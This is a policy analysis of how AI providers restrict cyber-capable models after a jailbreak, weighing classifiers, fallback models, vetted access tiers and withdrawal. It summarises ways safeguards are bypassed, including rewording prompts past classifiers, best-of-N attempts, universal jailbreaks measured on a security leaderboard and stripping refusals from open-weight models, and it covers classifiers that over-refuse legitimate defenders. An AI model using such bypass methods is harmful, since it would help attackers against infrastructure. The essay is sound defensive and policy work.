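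A provider can block a technique without knowing who is asking, because a classifier checks what people write. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. An attacker may get around the block by rewording the prompt. Anthropic also expects some jailbreaks to exploit a fundamental ability of the model, and these could take a long time to fix.

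### Widening the margin and falling back to a weaker model

A provider that can't predict how attackers will reword a technique can widen the safety margin, so that the classifier blocks anything similar. This should be quicker than training a new classifier, because the provider only changes how suspicious a request has to look before it is blocked. But it also blocks more legitimate requests from programmers and defenders, whose ordinary work often resembles an attack. By August many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

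The provider can narrow the margin again as its classifiers improve. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early tests.

A false positive does less harm when the blocked request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and the older model lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.2 still uses Opus 4.8 for blocked cyber requests but sends blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic may have kept the older model for cyber requests because Opus 5 did fairly well in the company's Firefox exploit test.

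*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives an idea of how much performance users lose when safeguards intervene. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. These were different tasks, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the loss. Outright refusals can lower scores much more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers.

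The fallback works only if the classifier flags the request. Amazon's researchers got their answers from Fable 5 itself, so their requests never triggered the fallback. Notifying honest users of a switch to the fallback may also help attackers learn which wordings to change.

Customers can't adjust any of this. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns companies that they depend on safeguards they don't operate. If the classifier wrongly blocks a bank's security team during an attack, the team can't switch the classifier off and has to work with the weaker answer.

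### Keeping data longer

Stored data helps a provider find the accounts to suspend and check whether anyone used a technique before it was reported, although it doesn't block anything itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Receiving 300 variations in an hour looks like an attack, even though any one of them might look like an odd question. The provider has to be storing traffic already, because it can't search deleted conversations.

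Anthropic's 30-day rule affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each time they do is recorded in a log they can't alter.

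The rule now covers every Fable and Mythos model from Fable 5 to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Some eligible businesses have a temporary exemption for Fable, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. The classifiers still check these businesses' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic can't search their past requests for patterns.

Many companies in regulated industries found it difficult to let Anthropic store their data, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. So Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, which opened as a public beta on 23 November. The customer keeps the data in its own cloud storage, and Anthropic's automated systems search it for misuse. When the system flags a pattern, the customer's security team reads the conversations and reports back, while Anthropic sees only monitoring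 metadata. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, The Stack reported.

This should work well when a thief has taken over a bank's account, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It offers less protection against a dishonest customer, because Anthropic relies on the customer to report what the customer's own staff did.

### How trusted access works

Monitoring usually catches misuse after it has begun. Trusted access is meant to keep likely attackers from reaching a capability by checking each user's identity, organisation and planned use.

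Individuals applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both also describe their security work. Successful applicants get at least Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers, which covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

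A company's own attack-testing team needs Red Team Access, which requires more evidence. The team must name its leader, give its approximate size, document the company's security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand is slowing reviews. It has no target decision time for Specialized Access, the tier for attack tests on systems such as power grids. Applicants for this tier must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

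A real company with an honest purpose may still not qualify. In its October guidance, Anthropic said it considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Lutnick had cited a similar risk of diversion in June and applied it to every foreign person, whereas Anthropic considers it for each applicant.

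OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work and keeps most existing safeguards. Daybreak Red adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and requires separate approval and stronger verification. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so two equally trustworthy applicants may receive different decisions.

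OpenAI used Daybreak to release GPT-6 Astra in stages. It delayed the model in August after finding critical hacking abilities in safety tests, then released it to Daybreak customers first, on 3 September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra is now widely available, and approved Red organisations get fewer refusals from it than ordinary users do.

Even Daybreak Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI introduced in November. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI added identity and account security requirements, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI announced in December that eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, could use the model through Daybreak Red.

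Anthropic started with selected partners in Project Glasswing, which began in April with companies including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. In June it added about 150 organisations in critical infrastructure sectors, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Glasswing members are moving into Specialized Access and don't need a new review for current models. Other organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programme.

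On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was also available on Amazon's US government cloud, for public-sector security teams that meet additional requirements. Some organisations in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed vulnerabilities between April and July. That suggests vetted defenders can make heavy use of these models, but Anthropic hasn't published how many of the vulnerabilities were serious or have been fixed.

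### Giving people the results without the model

A provider can also let people benefit from a restricted model without letting them prompt it. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run scans in its Claude Security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A customer selects some code and gets a list of flaws, with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but can't ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an exploit.

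Claude Enterprise customers can now scan with Mythos 5.2 this way even if they are outside the verification programme. Anthropic says the risk is much lower than with direct access, which seems right, because a jailbreak usually depends on the attacker's control of the prompt. Some risk remains because, although Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, a customer could try to scan an open-source program that a power company also uses. The resulting list of flaws would help an attacker who already knew how to write exploits.

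### Stolen and shared accounts

Once a provider has approved a user, that user's account becomes more valuable to a thief. The thief may get in with a stolen password, or without one by copying an API key, a secret code that lets a program use the model. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key remains useful. From 15 December, they must use a login method that resists phishing and stop using long-lived keys.

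The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself. For example, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Anthropic relies on the organisation to confirm that it follows other rules, such as those on background checks.

Limits on user numbers discourage sharing. An organisation can have up to 75 users with Red Team Access, and they must belong to the team named in the application. If the organisation exceeds its limit in the console, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. Defense Access has no default user limit. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access automatically covers everyone in the organisation, so an attacker could get it by taking over the account of an employee who has nothing to do with security.

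None of this stops a dishonest employee who has passed the checks. Anthropic therefore requires members without an exemption to let it retain data, and it can narrow or withdraw access. Security firms need separate approval to use the programme for clients. In the approved arrangement, the firm's own staff run the model and check the results, and the client never sees the raw output.

### Whether a small utility can get in

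A small water company can probably get Defense Access. Anthropic sets no minimum size, accepts applications from customers on inexpensive plans as well as Enterprise customers, and says this tier suits most infrastructure operators. The company would need to register its details and meet the login rules. It could then use Mythos to investigate a break-in or check whether a reported flaw affected its systems.

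Red Team Access would be much harder to get. Anthropic accepts a security obligation that applies to an infrastructure operator's sector as proof of a security programme, which helps companies without an expensive certificate. But the applicant still needs a testing team, and a utility with two IT employees is unlikely to have one.

Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. The requirements for a small firm include having been registered for at least a year and employing at least two testers with recognised certificates. The firm would also need approval to work for clients, which takes about a week. If the job included attacking the pump controls, the firm would probably need Specialized Access, and the utility might wait a long time for its test.

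Money is another obstacle. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. The company's support includes up to $25 million in AWS credits, enough for 500 eligible customers at $50,000 each. The credits expire at the end of March 2027, and a utility that doesn't use AWS can't benefit from them.

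Staff time may be scarcer than money. Anthropic expects confirming flaws to become a bottleneck and advises IT managers to reserve people for it, according to unwire.hk. A model that finds 200 possible flaws doesn't help a utility much if nobody has time to check them. The utility usually can't rewrite the software in its controllers either, because only the manufacturer can do that.

Small utilities may therefore gain more when someone else has access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers. The agency tested the flaws on real equipment and reported them to the manufacturer, which released fixes. Any operator with those routers could install the fixes without joining Daybreak.

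According to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, obtained Mythos but tested it only on small sets of data, because it didn't want to expose sensitive government and infrastructure data on servers it didn't control. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers think Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

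### Excluding a group, withdrawing a model or never releasing it

A provider can block a region within hours using internet and billing addresses. But an attacker abroad can disguise an address or borrow an account, while honest users in the region lose access. Excluding a nationality is much harder because it requires checking documents, and Anthropic had no way to do that in real time in June.

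The identity checks in the verification programme would solve only part of this problem today. They cover the person who applies on an organisation's behalf, but its administrators can add colleagues without a new application. They also don't cover Fable, which anyone can use. A second order like the one in June could therefore force Anthropic to close Fable to everyone again.

A provider can withdraw a model without knowing who its users are. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. Its statement that night, which IT-Online published, described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Withdrawal stops every attack that needs further answers from the model, but attackers keep any exploits they already have and can switch to other models. Defenders also lose the model, perhaps while still repairing the flaws they found with it.

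Withholding release avoids that sudden loss because nobody depends on the model yet. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said in April it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release other models of that class widely once it had new safeguards. Glasswing partners got time to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. That advantage shrinks as other developers catch up, and the longer a provider waits, the more sales it loses. Withholding also can't fix a jailbreak of a model that is already on sale, though a provider could hold back the next model if it had the same weakness.

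### What the safety frameworks require when a safeguard fails

The Frontier Model Forum found that AI developers' frameworks most often use capability thresholds to determine cyber risk. When a model can do something dangerous enough, the developer has to add safeguards or restrict the model. A jailbreak shows that the safeguards are weaker than the developer believed at release, but it fits awkwardly into this approach because it doesn't make the model any more capable.

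Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Google may respond to incidents after a model's release, but it sets no deadline for the process and doesn't specify when Google must withdraw a model. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level, Google prepares a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body has to approve it. If an incident later casts doubt on that argument, Google "may" update its safeguards, risk assessment or safety case. Any material change to the safety case goes back to the internal body.

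Google can also consider other companies' models, and may judge that its own model adds little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. This reasoning could justify leaving a jailbroken model on sale because a competitor's model is easier to jailbreak. The severity scales have the same moving-baseline problem.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, added public risk reports every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Those reports are too infrequent to guide a decision about a newly reported jailbreak. The June promises are more useful. Anthropic promised immediate countermeasures against confirmed jailbreaks of the most severe kind, which is a firmer commitment than Google's "may". But it didn't say what those countermeasures would be, so either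 a wider safety margin or a suspension could satisfy the promise.

OpenAI's framework also has a "critical" level for cyber abilities, and the company delayed Astra when the model reached that level in testing. This shows that OpenAI will hold a model back before launch, when no customer depends on it. The delay is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if someone broke Astra's safeguards now, because suspending the model would interrupt paying customers' work.

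Google's process and Anthropic's June promises both let the company choose the restriction. A government that wants a particular jailbreak to lead to a particular restriction would need to get a more specific commitment or use its legal powers.

### What pushes a provider towards a broader restriction

One reason to choose a broader restriction is that the provider can't tell attackers from other users. If a single account is using a jailbreak against a power company, the provider can close that account. If the requests come from hundreds of new accounts, or from the stolen accounts of real engineers, it may have to block the capability for everyone until it can separate them. Anthropic blocked penetration testing and exploit development on Fable 5 for this reason. It now lets verified users do this work with Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, but Fable 5.2 still blocks it for everyone.

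A jailbreak that works on many tasks also calls for a broader restriction. When a technique helps with only one task, the provider can block just that task. If the technique also unlocks malware and attacks on industrial controls, blocking the task in the original report leaves the others open. The provider could then send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while its staff work out how the technique functions. That would inconvenience every defender who uses the original model, but people could still use that model for other work.

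Even a narrow jailbreak is more serious when it has no quick fix, because attackers have longer to use it. Suppose a jailbreak relies on the model's ability to repair code. The provider can't remove that ability without making the model much less useful to programmers, so it might restrict code repair to verified users or accept more false positives for months.

The law can require a broad restriction even when none of these conditions applies to the jailbreak. On the public evidence, Amazon's technique was narrow and Anthropic soon found a way to block it. But by then, Lutnick's order had forced Anthropic to close both models to everyone.

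## Weighing a narrow restriction against a broad one

In June the government made this choice for Anthropic through its order. A provider that is free to choose has to weigh the attacks each restriction would stop against the legitimate work it would interrupt. Providers publish few of the figures needed for this comparison, so the example below uses invented ones.

### Counting the blocked requests

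Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A narrow filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. A wide filter, which deliberately blocks more requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The provider could also withdraw the model.

| Restriction | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
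|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 950 | 50 | 99,990 |
| Wide filter | 990 | 10 | 499,950 |
| Withdrawal | 1,000 | 0 | 9,999,000 |

The narrow filter blocks about 105 harmless requests for each malicious one it stops. Moving to the wide filter stops 40 more malicious requests but blocks 399,960 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each extra malicious request stopped. Withdrawal stops the last 10 malicious requests but blocks another 9,499,050 harmless ones, or about 950,000 for each.

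The wide filter lets 95% of harmless requests through, but only about one in 500 of the requests it blocks is malicious, because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one. If attackers sent 10,000 of the day's 10 million requests instead of 1,000, each extra malicious request caught by widening the filter would mean blocking about 1,000 more harmless ones. A provider that detects a wave of attacks therefore has a good reason to widen its filter for a few days and narrow it again afterwards.

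Comparing the filters on single requests can understate how much the wide one helps against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting past the narrow filter at least once, but only an 18% chance with the wide one. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and reuse what works. Still, more failed attempts give the provider's staff more chances to notice the attacker.

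Anthropic's new classifier, its response to Amazon's report, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic didn't say how much more often. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how many more harmless requests are flagged for each additional jailbreak attempt blocked.

### The break-even rule

A restriction is worth imposing when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost to other users. The wide filter is therefore better than the narrow one if:

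40 × average harm from a malicious request > 399,960 × average cost of blocking a harmless one

Suppose blocking a harmless request costs 10 cents, which is what an engineer paid $60 an hour earns in about six seconds. The wide filter is then worthwhile if the average malicious request would cause more than about $1,000 of harm. Going further and withdrawing the model is worthwhile only if that harm exceeds about $95,000.

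Many blocked requests do little harm. A security writer at Resilient Cyber was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when the classifier blocked his request and Opus 4.8 answered instead. He was irritated but could keep working. But if a bank's security team gets a weaker answer during a break-in, the bank could lose thousands of dollars.

The average also depends on whom the filter blocks. A cybersecurity classifier's false positives are mostly requests that look like security work, so defenders bear more than their share of the cost, and 10 cents may be too low. At $1 per blocked request, both thresholds would be ten times higher.

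### Attackers who go elsewhere

Blocking a request prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. If 80% of the attackers stopped by the wide filter can, its 40 extra catches make a difference in only 8 cases. The filter then blocks about 50,000 extra harmless requests for each of those 8 cases, and the break-even harm rises from $1,000 to $5,000.

| Share of stopped attackers who get the same help elsewhere | Harmless requests blocked per attack request the wide filter really prevents | The same figure for withdrawal |
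|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,999 | 949,905 |
| 50% | 19,998 | 1,899,810 |
| 80% | 49,995 | 4,749,525 |
| 95% | 199,980 | 18,998,100 |

At 100%, neither restriction prevents anything, so no level of harm would justify it.

The share depends on what the attacker wants to do. Anthropic said other public models could find the flaws in Amazon's report without any bypass, so the share for those flaws was probably close to 100%. It was much lower for harder work. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter against the order, said only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). If he was right, an attacker who wanted a fully autonomous attack in June had no substitute among publicly known models.

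Stamos also said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find every security flaw. He said Amazon did not claim to have done this. So the jailbreak was in the part of the range where switching was easy, while officials were worried about the part where it was hard.

### Whether another model would help a refused attacker

An attacker can switch to another company's model that has weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. Researchers have tested both.

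*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes how FAR.AI ran the same attacks on flagship models from four companies. The team made 1,000 attacks by combining known jailbreak techniques at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The team first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five fields, including cybersecurity. If an attack worked on at least half of a field's requests, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed that stage, on the field's full set of 72. Attacks that met FAR.AI's 75% threshold on the full set counted as universal.

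| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker who is refused by one model is likely to try others until he gives up, attracts attention or finds one that complies. Based on these results, he wouldn't have to try many.

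But the experiment measured only whether a model would cooperate. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or how much they would add to an attacker's abilities. They cite research suggesting that capable models keep their skills when jailbroken. Even so, a jailbreak does not make Grok 4.5 any better at hacking. The team also tested the models in ordinary chats, without tools that would let them carry out a long attack.

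Switching may be easier than it looks from the table, because an attacker with a single task doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and the automated graders missed about 11% of the successful cyber jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample. On the other hand, the dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which most attackers don't.

No attacks succeeded against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards. And it tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the result doesn't show how the safeguards of 12 June would have performed.

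Safeguards on open-weight models do little to stop an attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that they hardly slowed its testers, and anyone with a copy of a model can often remove its training to refuse. The main limit on an attacker is the model's skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models of different ages.

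On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on this test as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack.

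Switching to these models can also save money. At advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

So restricting a new hacking ability mostly delays access to it. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If the lag had held, open models would have matched it between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured, and its results didn't predict when open models would repeat them. A provider would need to test the particular ability it wants to restrict and retest it every few months.

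### Honest users can switch too

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, defenders often can too, so blocking defenders does less harm. This weakens the argument about switching as an objection to broad restrictions. Suppose 80% of the honest users whom the wide filter blocks also find equally good help. Only 79,992 of the extra blocks then do any harm. That is 9,999 for each of the 8 malicious requests with no substitute, the same ratio as at the start of the calculation.

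The open letter's signatories said that other models had abilities comparable to Fable 5's, and that many of them used those models for security audits every day, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. But they also said that removing Anthropic's models amounted to disarming Western defenders. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported that Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other".

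The letter's two claims are compatible if attackers can switch models more easily than defenders. There are reasons to think they can. A bank may need months to approve a new supplier, and its rules may forbid sending code to a Chinese company. A criminal can use a jailbroken or stolen account the same day. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders "are bound by policy" and attackers are not. But this difference matters less when a provider blocks a request than when it withdraws a model, because a Fable 5 user whose request is blocked gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and doesn't need to find another supplier.

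### The case for a broad restriction

Averages can obscure the most important danger, because nearly all malicious requests may do no harm while one helps to cause a blackout across several states. In the example, at 10 cents per blocked request, the wide filter costs about $40,000 a day more than the narrow one. That extra cost would be justified if the wide filter prevented one $10 billion blackout every 685 years. Withdrawal costs another $950,000 a day, which would be justified if it prevented one more such blackout every 29 years. Nobody can estimate risks that small with much confidence, so a cautious official could favour the broader measure without making extreme assumptions.

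Most of the people who would suffer in a blackout are not the provider's customers. Anthropic hears from programmers when a filter blocks too much, and it loses sales when it withdraws a model. A hospital that loses power because an attacker misused the model may never have dealt with Anthropic. A provider that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore restrict too little, which is a good reason for governments to take part in the decision.

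In the first hours, nobody may know what a jailbreak can do beyond the reported example. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that leaving the model available for two days would lead to an attack costing $1 billion. The expected harm is $10 million. Withdrawing the model for that time costs about $1.9 million more than using the wide filter, so a short withdrawal is the better choice even though the jailbreak will probably prove harmless.

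A provider can also restore access, while nobody can undo a blackout or take back an exploit that an attacker has copied. Anthropic said on 12 June that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. If a safeguard is likely to fail at some point, it makes sense to plan how to stop access quickly when it does.

Supporters of broad restrictions also have an answer to the argument that attackers will switch to a competitor's model. If every provider accepts that argument, none of them restricts anything, and attackers can switch as expected. If several providers act together, attackers have fewer models to switch to. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard based on defences that some developers already use. Bringing Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro up to that standard would probably do more to stop attackers whom Fable 5 refuses than widening Fable 5's filter again, although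 it wouldn't affect open-weight models.

These arguments best support a brief stop while testers find out what a jailbreak can do, and they weaken once the results arrive. If testers find after two days that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, each further day of withdrawal in the example costs $950,000 and prevents almost nothing. Keeping the model closed for 18 days instead of two would add about $15 million to the cost.

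The comparison between restored access and a blackout also omits that withdrawing the model can help cause a blackout. This happens if attackers exploit a flaw in a power company's software that defenders would otherwise have used the model to find first. Officials then have to compare two irreversible harms, and which is more likely depends on how much the model was helping defenders.

### What defenders lost in June 2026

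The best evidence of that comes from work that defenders did before the suspension. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reported that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 security bugs in version 148. The two projects may have differed in size and effort, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the models, but it suggests that a defender who falls back on an older model can miss many vulnerabilities.

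Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, tested Mythos on working code from critical parts of its network. The model combined several minor bugs and wrote code to check whether an attacker could exploit them. Writing such code matters to a team that has thousands of possible flaws and time to fix only a few, but it is also the work that Anthropic tries hardest to keep from unvetted users.

 

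The losses during the suspension are harder to establish. Neehar Pathare, head of the Indian security firm 63SATS Cybertech, said that Indian banks and payment companies had to return to older testing tools and manual code reviews, according to Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*. He said this stretched repairs from hours to weeks. But he also described these companies as still designing their testing systems around the models. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so much of what they lost was probably planned work.

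Anthropic's other models also remained available. Korman pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Experts told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that companies don't need the most advanced models to defend against AI-driven hacking, and that most small and medium-sized firms can't get them because of high costs and changing access rules. The suspension may therefore have changed very little for a small water company.

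None of these accounts identifies an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The losses fell mainly on a fairly small number of skilled teams, but those teams often fix software that many other people use. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, for example, make the browser's users safer.

The timing makes even a short interruption more harmful. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* argues that defenders have limited time to repair old weaknesses before AI-enabled attacks become far more common. OpenAI sells models to defenders, so it benefits from this argument, but AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag supports it. An 18-day suspension uses up 8% to 15% of a lead that long.

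Peter Swire, a former adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Stokel-Walker that the United States harms its own security if its allies can't use the best tools to protect their infrastructure. He compared the order to the export rules of the early 1990s, which treated encryption products as munitions until the Clinton administration relaxed many of them. Customers who fear another sudden shutdown may also choose a Chinese model. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported the argument that GLM-5.2 was already filling the gap, although AISI's tests put that model months behind the leading American ones.

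### Effects on reporting and on future releases

A broad restriction can also change what people do the next time they find a jailbreak. A researcher has a reason to keep quiet if her report might close a product for millions of users, including her own employer. A competitor has a reason to report even a minor finding, because it could take a rival's model off the market. Both are predictions, and the events of June don't show how often either would happen.

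The evidence of concern about developers is more direct. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that security leaders feared the order would discourage American companies from building tools that find and fix flaws. By then nearly 150 of them had signed the letter. Defense One (2026) reported that the letter asked for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate". Allowing time to fix a problem would make reporting it less damaging for everyone involved, but the delay would be hard to justify if criminals were already using the jailbreak.

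Anthropic's objection that its competitors also couldn't meet the government's standard has some mathematical support. Resilient Cyber reported that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A rule that shut down any model with a known jailbreak would therefore eventually shut down all of them.

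The proof doesn't cover how hard it is to find a working prompt, which varies between models. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. A government could require a model to withstand a published set of attacks, or restrict it only when a jailbreak gives attackers a serious new ability. Developers can meet standards like these, so the objection is a good reason to reject a rule against all jailbreaks, but not every rule that allows a broad restriction.

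### The facts that should decide

The choice depends most on whether the jailbreak gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere, which testers can often determine within days. If it doesn't, a broad restriction burdens honest users and prevents very little, however alarming the target sounds.

If the jailbreak does add something new, the choice depends on how much damage it could do before a narrower measure takes effect. A technique that finds flaws in one make of controller may be serious, but the provider can block the technique and warn the manufacturer. Disabling the affected capability for everyone is justified if the technique produces complete attacks on many kinds of industrial equipment and criminals are already using it from accounts the provider can't identify. Withdrawing the whole model makes sense only if the provider can't disable that capability separately.

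The provider also needs to know which defenders would lose access and what they could use instead. Letting vetted infrastructure operators keep access can prevent much of the harm of a broad restriction. Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for some US operators two weeks into the suspension, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It could have done so on the first day if it had already had a list of vetted operators.

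A broad restriction should last only as long as it takes to find out these facts. On the public evidence from June, a stop of a day or two was defensible because officials had heard about a bypass and didn't know how far it went. Once testing showed that weaker models could produce the same results, the case for keeping both models closed depended on evidence that the government has not published.

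## Restoring access and checking that the fix holds

A provider needs more evidence to end a restriction than to start one. It has to show that its fix works, and somebody has to keep watching in case attackers find a way around it. Anthropic took several of these steps before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and it kept changing the safeguards for months afterwards.

### Building the fix

Anthropic dealt with Amazon's technique by training a new classifier. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes how Anthropic was building such classifiers by September. The company collected examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible.

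A classifier trained on examples may learn their wording rather than the behaviour they have in common. Testers can check for this by keeping some examples out of the training data. Suppose the staff write 200 rewordings of a technique, train the classifier on 150 and test it on the other 50. If it blocks 149 of the 150 but only 35 of the 50, it relies too heavily on the wording it was trained on, and an attacker who rewords the prompt has about a 30% chance of getting through.

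Another test measures how much help a user gets. Fable 5.1's classifiers triggered consistently on all the hacking tests Anthropic tried, so the model did about as well as its fallback, Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that openly worded requests don't reach the stronger model. To learn whether jailbroken requests reach it, a tester would have to repeat the same tasks using the jailbreak.

### What "over 99%" shows

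Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company didn't say how many attempts it made or how much the wording varied.

If a tester makes 100 attempts and none succeed, she can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, she needs about 300 attempts without a success.

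Even a 1% success rate can be enough for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 10 times would have a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the classifier blocks 99% | The same chance if it blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
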